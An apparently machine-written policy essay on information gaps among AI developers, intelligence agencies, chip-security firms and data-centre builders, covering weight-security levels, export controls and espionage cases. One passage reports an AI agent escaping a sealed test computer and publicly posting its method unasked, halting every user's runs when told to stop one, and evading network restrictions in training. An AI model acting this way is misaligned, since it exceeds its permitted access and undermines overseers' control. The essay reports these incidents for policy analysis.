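# Information silos between AI developers, intelligence agencies, hardware security companies and cloud builders

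## The four groups and what an information silo is

AI developers, intelligence agencies, hardware security companies and cloud builders build, guard and house the most advanced AI systems. Each group learns things in its work that the others cannot easily find out, and these gaps in shared knowledge are information silos. A developer knows what its unreleased model can do. An intelligence service may know which foreign states are trying to steal the model. The engineers who test the chips know where the protections fail, and the company that owns the building knows who can enter the server hall. Officials who must decide whether to restrict the model, or in which country it may run, need several of these facts at once. For now the problem is largely American, because most of the companies are American and so are the laws that bind them.

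### Who they are and who pays them

Frontier AI developers ("developers" for short) train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the best known. Investors and paying users fund them, and they answer to boards and shareholders. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay on protecting American AI from foreign states, Nevo gives two reasons why this arrangement produces less security than the public would want. First, a company bears only part of the harm when a foreign state tampers with its model. For example, a backdoor meant for wartime does the company no harm in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them.

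The national security agencies are a state's intelligence, defence, law-enforcement and cyber-defence bodies. In the United States they include the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Congress funds them, and they answer to the president, congressional committees and the courts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a less typical member of this group because it belongs to the Commerce Department, but it tests AI models for national security risks. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre recently changed its name, has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

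AI hardware security companies make or test the protections in AI chips, servers and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device). The group includes the security teams of chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, as well as specialists such as Rambus, which licenses security circuits to chip makers, and Eclypsium, which checks firmware for tampering. Their money comes from the companies that make, buy and run the hardware. They answer to these customers, and also to the Commerce Department when they want to ship controlled products abroad.

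Cloud builders construct data centres and rent out the computers inside. The largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, mainly rent out AI chips. AI developers are among the biggest tenants of both. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI based on more than 100 interviews, found no consistent framework for data centre security. Builders typically follow whatever security terms their tenants write into the contract, so the security of a site depends on what the tenant thought to ask for.

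The four groups are roles, and one company can play several. ARI, an advocacy group, divides the AI industry in a similar way, into model development, computing infrastructure, chip design and manufacture, and delivery to customers. Google does all of these. Its chip designers can share information informally with its model builders, but when a smaller developer rents Nvidia chips from a neocloud, the same information has to pass between separate companies.

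Intelligence agencies are separate from even the largest companies. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, described the divide between AI developers and the government in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026). She argued that developers lack classified threat intelligence and don't understand military principles such as proportionality, which limits the civilian harm an attack may cause. She also argued that the government lacks the developers' understanding of how models fail, for instance through sycophancy, where a model shifts its answers to please the user. Neuberger is not neutral, since she thinks Anthropic overreached when it pressed the Pentagon to accept limits beyond the law. But she finds ignorance on both sides, which is some reason to take her diagnosis seriously.

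### Model weights, data centres and the five security levels

Most of the security effort protects a very large file containing the model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, said in a talk that the thief can also strip out the safety training (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*).

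The defenders' main advantage is the size of a frontier model's weights, which run to terabytes. Nobody can memorise them, and a thief has trouble moving them out unnoticed. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, calls them "uniquely defensible" for this reason. But some algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a better model, can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. Protecting know-how therefore depends largely on people, while protecting weights depends much more on machines and buildings, which is why the hardware companies and cloud builders matter as much as they do.

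The buildings are AI data centres, which house specialised chips and the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Developers use them to train models and to run finished models to answer users, which is called inference. The largest clusters hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

RAND also supplied the terms people use to discuss how well a site protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 6 government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined one security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

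| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
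| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

Confidential computing, in the fourth row, is hardware protection that prevents a machine's owner from reading data and weights while they are in use.

The four groups need each other to reach the top security level, SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need the national security community's help to get there. Thiergart likewise said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to work together. In May 2025 she estimated that most developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, but her estimate rested on no published data and is now well over a year old. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a first version of a standard for SL5, *SL5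 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The disagreement may partly reflect which attacks each expert had seen. Part of it also came from the measures that slow researchers down, which caused the most argument.

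### What counts as a silo

An information silo exists when one group holds a fact, another group needs it for a decision it must make, and no regular channel carries it from one to the other. A group needs a fact if knowing it could reasonably change the decision. A channel is regular if someone is responsible for sending the fact, someone is responsible for receiving it, and it arrives in time for the decision.

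A breach at OpenAI in 2023 fits the definition. According to IAPS, the company judged that the intruder was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government, and chose not to notify the authorities. Most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents. But the FBI and the NSA may hold evidence that no company has about whether an intruder works for a foreign state. OpenAI's judgment may well have been right, but the agencies had no opportunity to check it.

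Secrecy alone does not make a silo. Organisations often withhold information on purpose because the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit of sharing it, a practice usually called compartmentation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights inside a company, with access only for staff who need to know. They acknowledge the burdens, which at the highest levels include isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Governments also withhold information about hardware. Nevo mentions that the US government has in some cases declined to share anti-tamper technology, which resists physical interference with a device, because of its sensitivity.

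Compartmentation can also meet all three conditions. It differs from a silo because the channel is missing by choice: somebody who knew of the need weighed it against the danger of a leak and decided to withhold the fact. If nobody made that comparison, or the person who made it didn't know that a builder somewhere could use the fact, then it is a silo, however the document is marked. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, because the reasoning tends to be as secret as the fact. Any claim that agencies are "siloing" a particular piece of classified knowledge therefore has to stay provisional.

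A trade secret that nobody else needs fails the second condition. For example, no security decision depends on the discount that a neocloud gives its biggest tenant. Other trade secrets can meet the condition. IAPS notes that AI chip designs are proprietary, which makes it hard for independent researchers to study side-channel attacks, where an attacker infers secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Anyone deciding how to protect a site would want to know how vulnerable its chips are to these attacks.

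Sometimes nobody has the answer. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could keep running its models at all under SL5, and RAND's experts mostly agreed that they did not know how feasible AI-specific attacks are. Research might fill these gaps, but sharing cannot. A more awkward case is an answer that no group holds but that several could work out together. Harris and Harris argue that only the intelligence community, working with experts from chip designers, data centre companies and developers, could estimate how exposed a site is to attacks through stray emissions. If they are right, the silo consists of separately held pieces of knowledge that must be combined before anyone can make the estimate.

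### Three hard examples

The first case is a secret attack technique that, if shared with a data centre's builder, would let the builder fix a weakness that is cheap to exploit. Harris and Harris describe something close to this. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who quickly saw a way to disable it for a tiny fraction of what the damage would cost, and who thought simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Harris and Harris blacked out the method on request, so readers cannot check the claim, which rests on unnamed sources in a report that argues for much heavier government involvement. If the claim is true, keeping the method from the public is sensible compartmentation, but keeping it from the people who design such sites is harder to defend, especially since an official could tell a builder which part to add without explaining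 the attack. The security lead of the inspected site evidently heard about the problem, because the visitors asked him how long repairs would take. Builders elsewhere had no such visit, so for them this is a silo. If the technique were formally classified, the same problem would arise, with added legal obstacles to sharing it.

Rumour is the second test of the definition. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous capability while testing an unreleased model, and officials hear of it from a friend of an employee. This is still a silo, even if the rumour is accurate, because the definition concerns the channel and not whether one fact happens to get through. Harris and Harris call the Silicon Valley gossip mill "a surprisingly reliable source of information" for anyone who knows the right people, but it reaches only those who have such contacts. Gossip seldom includes the test conditions or the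 error rate, and an official can hardly cite it in an order to a company. The developer also has no chance to correct it.

In the third example, a fact is public, but the other group never reads the place where it was published. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain attack tools or presumed them infeasible. One of its examples is a cable, sold openly for $180, that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. RAND does not say how many experts were unaware. An unread publication counts as a silo only when a group needs the fact for a decision and employs nobody to look for it where such facts appear. This kind of silo deserves separate treatment because it is easier to fix. The group needs someone to do the reading, while the other two examples call for a clearance or a reporting duty.

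### The decisions at issue

Five kinds of decision depend on facts that lie with more than one group.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on government orders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The order required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, and Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to ensure it complied. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders could not see which facts it was based on. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, records that the department ended the order on 30 June.

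Governments and companies must also decide where model weights may be stored. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which assets and kinds of work may go to which countries, and on what conditions. Google, whose philanthropic arm funds the project, has an obvious interest in the answer.

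The builder and the tenant mostly decide how strongly to protect a site, though regulators can step in. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the Commerce Department drafted limits on the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centres, and that the administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. Nothing in that account suggests that officials lacked information, and some security decisions are made for diplomatic reasons that better information would not have changed.

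The Commerce Department decides which chips can be exported, and that decision depends heavily on knowing who the buyer really is. Harris and Harris give the example of a January 2025 rule that capped some countries at 50,000 advanced chips but did not count orders of fewer than 1,700. The exemption suited Chinese firms, which had a history of importing controlled chips through subsidiaries. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but buyers are still hard to identify. An intelligence service may know who is behind a company that orders chips when the seller does not.

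The last decision is how to respond to an incident. In autumn 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in one of the company's executive conference rooms. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake American AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. He did not say that a foreign state was behind it, and the right response depends a good deal on whether one was. At its first meeting, the force set up committees, including one on reporting and response.

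The table below lists the main facts that each decision needs, by the group most likely to hold them.

| Decision | Developers | National security agencies | Hardware security companies | Cloud builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model's release | Test results, strength of safeguards | Who would misuse it, what rival states already have | Little | Where copies run and for whom |
| Where weights may be stored | What a thief could do with the model | Threats in the host country | Whether the chips can hide weights from the site's owner | Ownership and staffing of the site |
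| How strongly to protect a site | Which models will run there | Methods that states use | Weak points in chips and firmware | Layout, suppliers, cost of changes |
| Which chips to export | How much computing power a dangerous capability takes | Who stands behind the buyer | What the chip can do, how easily a buyer could defeat its controls | Who rents the chips after the sale |
| How to answer an incident | Logs of what the model or intruder did | Who was behind it, whether there are other victims | Whether the hardware is still trustworthy | Which machines and tenants it touched |

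## What AI developers know

AI developers know things that officials don't mainly because their staff work with a new model for weeks before customers can, and because the companies keep records of what customers do with it after release.

### Five kinds of knowledge

Officials would probably most want to know what an unreleased model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model, describes the period before release in unusual detail. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, largely because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's technical staff who used it estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they were without AI, though the company cautioned that research as a whole did not speed up by nearly as much. If officials learned such things in advance, they could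 restrict a model before customers had it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order reached Anthropic when customers were already using the two models it covered.

Developers also see misuse in user accounts. Anthropic runs automated classifiers that sort cyber requests into three groups: prohibited uses such as building computer worms, high-risk work such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and usually harmless work such as looking for vulnerabilities. With Mythos Preview, it monitored these requests but did not block them, so that the vetted partners could do defensive work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its model GPT-6 Astra, the company applies stricter refusals to accounts that it rates as higher risk and monitors their conversations in more context. With such records, officials could cut off particular customers instead of a whole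 class of people. It is not public whether the Commerce Department had seen any such records before its June order against all foreign nationals.

AI developers also know about incidents with their own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked it to stop one test run, and it stopped similar runs for every user. During training, the model got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes, which would come to a few dozen successes in a sample of several hundred thousand.

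These records can help a government decide how to respond to an intrusion. Officials may learn from a developer's logs that no foreign state was involved, as in the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI test. The records could also change what officials choose to regulate, because rules that apply only when a model is released would not cover any of the incidents above.

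AI developers know the weaknesses in their own security better than outsiders, who have mostly had to guess. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, estimated that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart's estimate 15 months later was similar. Companies sometimes reveal a weakness by announcing a fix. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It later reported that it had begun encrypting checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, as part of securing its work on Astra. A government deciding where weights may be stored, or which sites need help from the NSA, would want to know about such weaknesses before they are fixed.

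The last kind of information that developers hold is their plans for training and computing power. In summer 2026 OpenAI held back a large training run for future versions of Astra, restarted it on 28 August and told the public on 1 September. It did not disclose the size of the run or what it expected the resulting model to do. Published policies have also become a less reliable guide to such plans. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

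Training plans matter most for decisions about chip exports, because officials have to judge how much of the American lead depends on having more chips. It also helps them to know why models are improving. Anthropic found that its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. It credited specific advances by human researchers but didn't publish the details, although it told external reviewers more. If a lead depends more on ideas than on chips, export controls protect less of it and preventing leaks becomes more important.

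### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview shows that a developer can know a dangerous fact long before the public does. Early training results suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a model back for a 24-hour review before staff could use it widely. Specialists ran about a dozen quick checks, including one for whether the model would try to steal its own weights. They found no sign that it was pursuing coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic made the first early version available to staff on 24 February 2026.

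Anthropic has not published a weekly log, so the dates for the next few weeks are approximate. At the end of February it knew that the model was strong and had passed the review, but it later admitted that it had not yet known how risky the early versions were. The review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared in long sessions on networked computers. Anthropic learned of this behaviour only by monitoring real use, and then changed the model's training at several points.

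Anthropic made most or all of the cyber findings in March. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes the results published in April as covering roughly a month. Anthropic wrote that "over the past few weeks" it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. By late March at the latest, then, the company had information that any national cyber-defence agency would want.

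Some outsiders may have known by then too. Anthropic gave early versions to pilot users and had external testers, including government organisations, evaluate the model for cyber and other risks. In one external test, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic did not say when these outsiders had access, which government organisations were involved or what those organisations were told about the flaws, so it is unclear whether the officials who needed the information had it.

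Barring a leak, everyone else had to wait until 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, when Anthropic published the system card and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) set out the technical findings. On 8 June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. An agency that tells others how quickly to install software fixes would want to know this at once, but it is not publicly known when Anthropic first learned it.

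Six weeks is a long time if a hostile state is close to the same capability, but it gives a company little time to work out what its model can do. Early assessments can also be wrong. In the first weeks of internal use, people claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. An official briefed in early March might well have heard the overstated claims.

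OpenAI warned the public about Astra at an earlier stage. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level in its safety policy for models expected to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. A developer can therefore warn people while it is still unsure and before customers have the model. OpenAI did not say in its September post when its staff began using Astra, so outsiders cannot work out how long only OpenAI had the capability. The government was also not fully ready to receive such warnings. Axios reported in August that companies briefed on a planned review before release still did not know how to engage the government, how long a review would take or what officials hoped to learn.

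### How much developers disclose

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company earned a point only if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had acted. Two people separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company earned 53% of the points.

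Four indicators concern information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies earned the point for a forum by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Wang and colleagues did not count other dealings with government, such as selling it software or testifying in Congress.

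The count of two out of 16 probably understates what companies share. A company that briefs the NSA in secret would score zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may not be authorized to reveal what they have told a government. Several of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not frontier developers and may have little to report. But an agreement that gives an agency access to a model does not show that the agency learned anything in time to use it.

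Companies published even less about the security of their weights. The paper gives the average score on this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The figures differ because the text gives Palantir, a data analysis company, a score of zero, while the score table gives it full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of defences would help a thief, but it leaves officials who rely on public sources with almost no information.

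*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median framework scored 18% overall. One criterion covered promises to share information with peers and government. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%, while seven of the 12 scored 25% or less.

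OpenAI scored only 10% on this criterion, although Wang and colleagues credited it and one other company with sharing information with government. These results are compatible because OpenAI had an agreement with the institute but did not specify in its framework what it would share, so officials could not count on receiving any particular information. G42's high score is of limited use to Washington because G42 promised the more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates.

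Written promises can also change. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI committed in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August said only that it "may" do so. Anthropic's 90% score may be out of date as well. It rests partly on a promise to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protection than a particular "AI Safety Level", and Anthropic stopped using those levels as thresholds in its February 2026 policy. The promise may survive in different wording, but the score doesn't show whether it does.

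### What developers cannot find out alone

A developer sees what a user asks for but often cannot tell whom the user works for. A request to look for flaws in a piece of software may come from the software's owner, a student or a foreign intelligence officer, and the text can be identical in all three cases. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer, although the order covered only foreign nationals. If it could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, it is unlikely to know which of them secretly work for a state.

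Security logs can also miss attacks, so a developer that finds no trace of a theft cannot conclude that none took place. In his 2024 talk, Ladish argued that victims never detect most attacks by states, citing leaked NSA target lists that contain many operations that never became public. This evidence is indirect, since a victim may detect an attack and not disclose it.

Developers also find it hard to judge real-world danger from test results. The simulated networks that Mythos Preview broke into had weak security and no active defenders. The model failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. Anthropic treats these results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A developer can only guess how many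 real power stations or ministries are as poorly defended as the simulations.

The problem is worse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. In one trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical shortcomings. But the company also wrote that real risk depends on hands-on laboratory skill, practical constraints and access to materials, which are all hard to quantify. A state weapons programme might be stuck on the step where the model helps most, or might have passed it years ago. An intelligence service that watches the programme may know which, but the developer has no lawful way to find out for itself.

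## What intelligence and security agencies know

Intelligence agencies can intercept foreign communications, recruit agents abroad and break into other states' computers. They therefore hold facts about attackers and rival states that no developer, chip maker or cloud builder can lawfully collect.

### What only a state can collect

An agency learns how hostile states attack by watching their operations, investigating their victims and running similar operations itself, while a company sees only the attacks it detects on its own systems. If a foreign service is saving a technique for wartime, or has used it only against other governments, private defenders may never have seen it. Harris and Harris heard from national security professionals about ways to tamper with data centre components during manufacture, for spying or sabotage. They concluded that inspecting the hardware on arrival would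 not be enough against a state that controls much of the supply chain, as China does. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the parts. No commercial builder can do that, so builders must choose which parts to worry about, and the details that would help them choose are redacted.

Hostile states sometimes obtain the agencies' secrets while private defenders remain unaware of them. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged Peter Williams with selling eight trade secrets to a buyer in Russia for $1.3 million, according to Online.ua's *US government contractor charged with espionage for selling classified data to Russia* (2025), which relayed a Reuters report. British business registers listed him as head of L3Harris Trenchant, a firm that develops hacking tools for national security work. Prosecutors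 did not name the companies he allegedly stole from. If the secrets did concern such tools, Russia may now have methods unknown to the people who guard American data centres, and withholding them from those defenders no longer protects much.

Agencies also collect intelligence on foreign AI programmes. Anyone can test a Chinese model after its release, but only someone with access to the laboratory can say what the next one will do. The Cipher Brief reports that in June 2026 Representative Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said China was "months, if not now weeks," from matching American frontier AI. If he is right, holding back an American model gives very little time before China has a comparable one. Developers must decide whether to hold one back without knowing whether classified intelligence supports his estimate, and they know equally little about foreign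 weapons programmes.

The identities of agents and front companies matter more from day to day. In mid-2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use front companies to get around chip export controls, according to Liberal.gr's *Γερουσιαστές των ΗΠΑ προειδοποιούν τον CEO της Nvidia για το επικείμενο ταξίδι*. A chip seller can check an order against published lists, but front companies are set up to pass that check. Developers have the same trouble with job applicants. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. The company can discover that a name is false, but it usually takes an intelligence agency to find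 out which state, if any, sent the applicant.

Finally, agencies can learn how AI models perform against classified systems, which developers cannot use for practice. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the NSA and CISA to set classified benchmarks for deciding when a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The order also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to such models before release, though developers may refuse. A developer that agrees might never learn the full results. US intelligence agencies had early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic staff were working with the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. The government then restricted both models on the advice of national security authorities. Classified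 test results may have prompted that advice.

### Gladstone AI's visit to a data centre

In their April 2025 report for Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris argued that the methods available to hostile states are more advanced than hyperscalers, developers, chip designers and data centre suppliers can know. They interviewed former special forces operators, former state hackers, data centre builders, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at AI developers, among others. In November 2024, they and the former special forces operators toured a site that housed a hyperscaler's AI clusters, and much of their argument rests on that tour.

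The visitors asked questions that a commercial auditor might not, including who had made the fire alarms, which company had constructed the building, and where the minerals in the AI chips had been processed. One former operator estimated that an attacker with the right parts could destroy a key component for under $20,000. Asked how long repairs would take, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." Another operator described a different attack, which Harris and Harris estimated would cost under $30,000. They concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months.

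The estimate is rough. People with experience of similar operations estimated the cost, and the man who ran the site's security estimated the repair time, but nobody carried out the attack or published a costing. The budget presumably leaves out years of military training. The $2 billion is the value of the whole site, and the loss would be smaller because most of the equipment would survive. But even if the attack cost ten times as much, any state could still afford it. The long repair time is also plausible, because many data centre components are on back-order for years.

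The visit is weaker evidence for the central claim than it first appears, because a $20,000 strike on an exposed component is not an advanced method. The site was vulnerable because nobody with experience of such attacks had looked at it, and a company can fix that by hiring someone with that experience. Harris and Harris similarly recommend that builders bring in such people at the design stage. The doctored components are better evidence of methods that companies cannot know about, but they are also the evidence that the public has to take most on trust.

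Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, offers some support. Harris and Harris told him of two attacks they had learned about from national security officials and data centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre. In the other, they targeted a single component whose loss would have shut down a similar site for months. These accounts come from the same investigation, so they do not confirm it independently. From outside the investigation, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that criminal gangs had already hacked into Nvidia and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable than those gangs. That is a good reason to think the companies are outmatched, but it does not show that the attackers' methods are beyond what companies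 can know.

The boldest claim in Harris and Harris's report is that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier AI developer in the United States. They cite public cases, including the theft of trade secrets from Google and a breach of Microsoft's cloud, which show that Chinese spies try hard and sometimes succeed. Their other evidence comes from unnamed insiders. One researcher recalled a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on all of its work. A former OpenAI researcher said that the company's leaders knew China had "probably penetrated them", but added that he was guessing and had no direct knowledge of what they thought. OpenAI told Perrigo that the report's claims about its security appeared to be outdated.

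Gladstone advises the US government on AI security, so it stands to gain when officials worry about the subject. The claim could still be true, and penetration of at least some developers seems likely. But the public evidence is much too weak to support "almost certainly" for all of them. Harris and Harris said the unredacted report had circulated in the White House, where officials could have asked the intelligence agencies whether it was right.

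### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told business and political leaders to prepare for much more capable cyberattacks. They wrote that AI models capable of serious cyber exploitation were months away from broad availability. According to an analysis by a former intelligence officer in The Cipher Brief, the agencies were worried about systems that let a non-expert coordinate a complex intrusion, which until recently had taken a trained team. The agencies expected this ability to spread from advanced states to mid-tier criminal groups.

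Outside experts who examined the models replied that the threat was not wholly new. The agencies conceded that the main remedy was the familiar one of installing software fixes faster and controlling who can log in to which systems. The former officer accepted both points but argued that AI changes the speed and potentially the number of attacks. Mythos Preview could exploit newly disclosed flaws quickly, which is consistent with his argument.

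Most of the technical news in the warning therefore came from outside the agencies. Anthropic had published its findings on Mythos Preview 11 weeks earlier. The agencies could add an estimate of when other groups would have similar tools, because that timing depends partly on what rival states and criminals are doing in secret. But an outsider cannot tell whether the estimate came from secret intelligence or from extending public trends. A hospital or power company could take the warning as a reason to spend more on security, but could not learn from it which attackers to expect.

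### The espionage cases of 2026

The most prominent case concerned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She was a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. By late 2024 the US Commerce and Justice departments were investigating whether Megaspeed was smuggling chips into China, according to *How Jensen Huang’s Affair Spiraled Into a National Security Nightmare*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Megaspeed has said it operates legally.

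American agencies were intercepting Alice Huang's communications. When officials asked for the name of an American who appeared in them, they learned it was Jensen Huang, NDTV's *A Chinese Spy, Nvidia's CEO And A Secret Memo That Reached Marco* reports, citing the New York Times. In spring 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw a classified memo on the matter. It cited intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang to collect information on Jensen Huang, according to Barnes, Mickle and colleagues in *China’s top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*. Their sources said Beijing wanted to learn about American AI chips and perhaps to influence Nvidia to push for selling its best ones to China.

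The allegation that Alice Huang spied for China is unproven. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) says that Attorney General Todd Blanche stated on 12 November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, and that CNN reported disagreement among people familiar with the evidence about its strength. China denies that she worked for it. Jensen Huang admitted an affair, and President Trump said that Jensen Huang had told him he had no idea she might be a spy.

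An Nvidia spokesman said US intelligence officials never gave Huang a defensive briefing, which is a warning that a foreign service may be targeting someone. If so, the company lacked a fact it needed to protect its secrets. Whether this was a silo or deliberate compartmentation depends on why officials did not warn him. National Herald's *The Jensen Huang file*, an opinion piece, suggests three reasons: a warning could have exposed the surveillance or the criminal investigation, it would have clashed with the administration's reopening of chip sales to China, or the president had heard the intelligence and was unmoved.

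Some evidence supports the first reason. In 2025 Nvidia's general counsel contacted the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau about Megaspeed. Justice Department officials then took over the investigation, partly because they feared the contact had tainted it. But Nvidia executives did learn of the investigations in mid-2025, and the company says it banned sales to Megaspeed that June. Officials may have judged that they could let Nvidia know about the suspected smuggling but not about the suspected spy.

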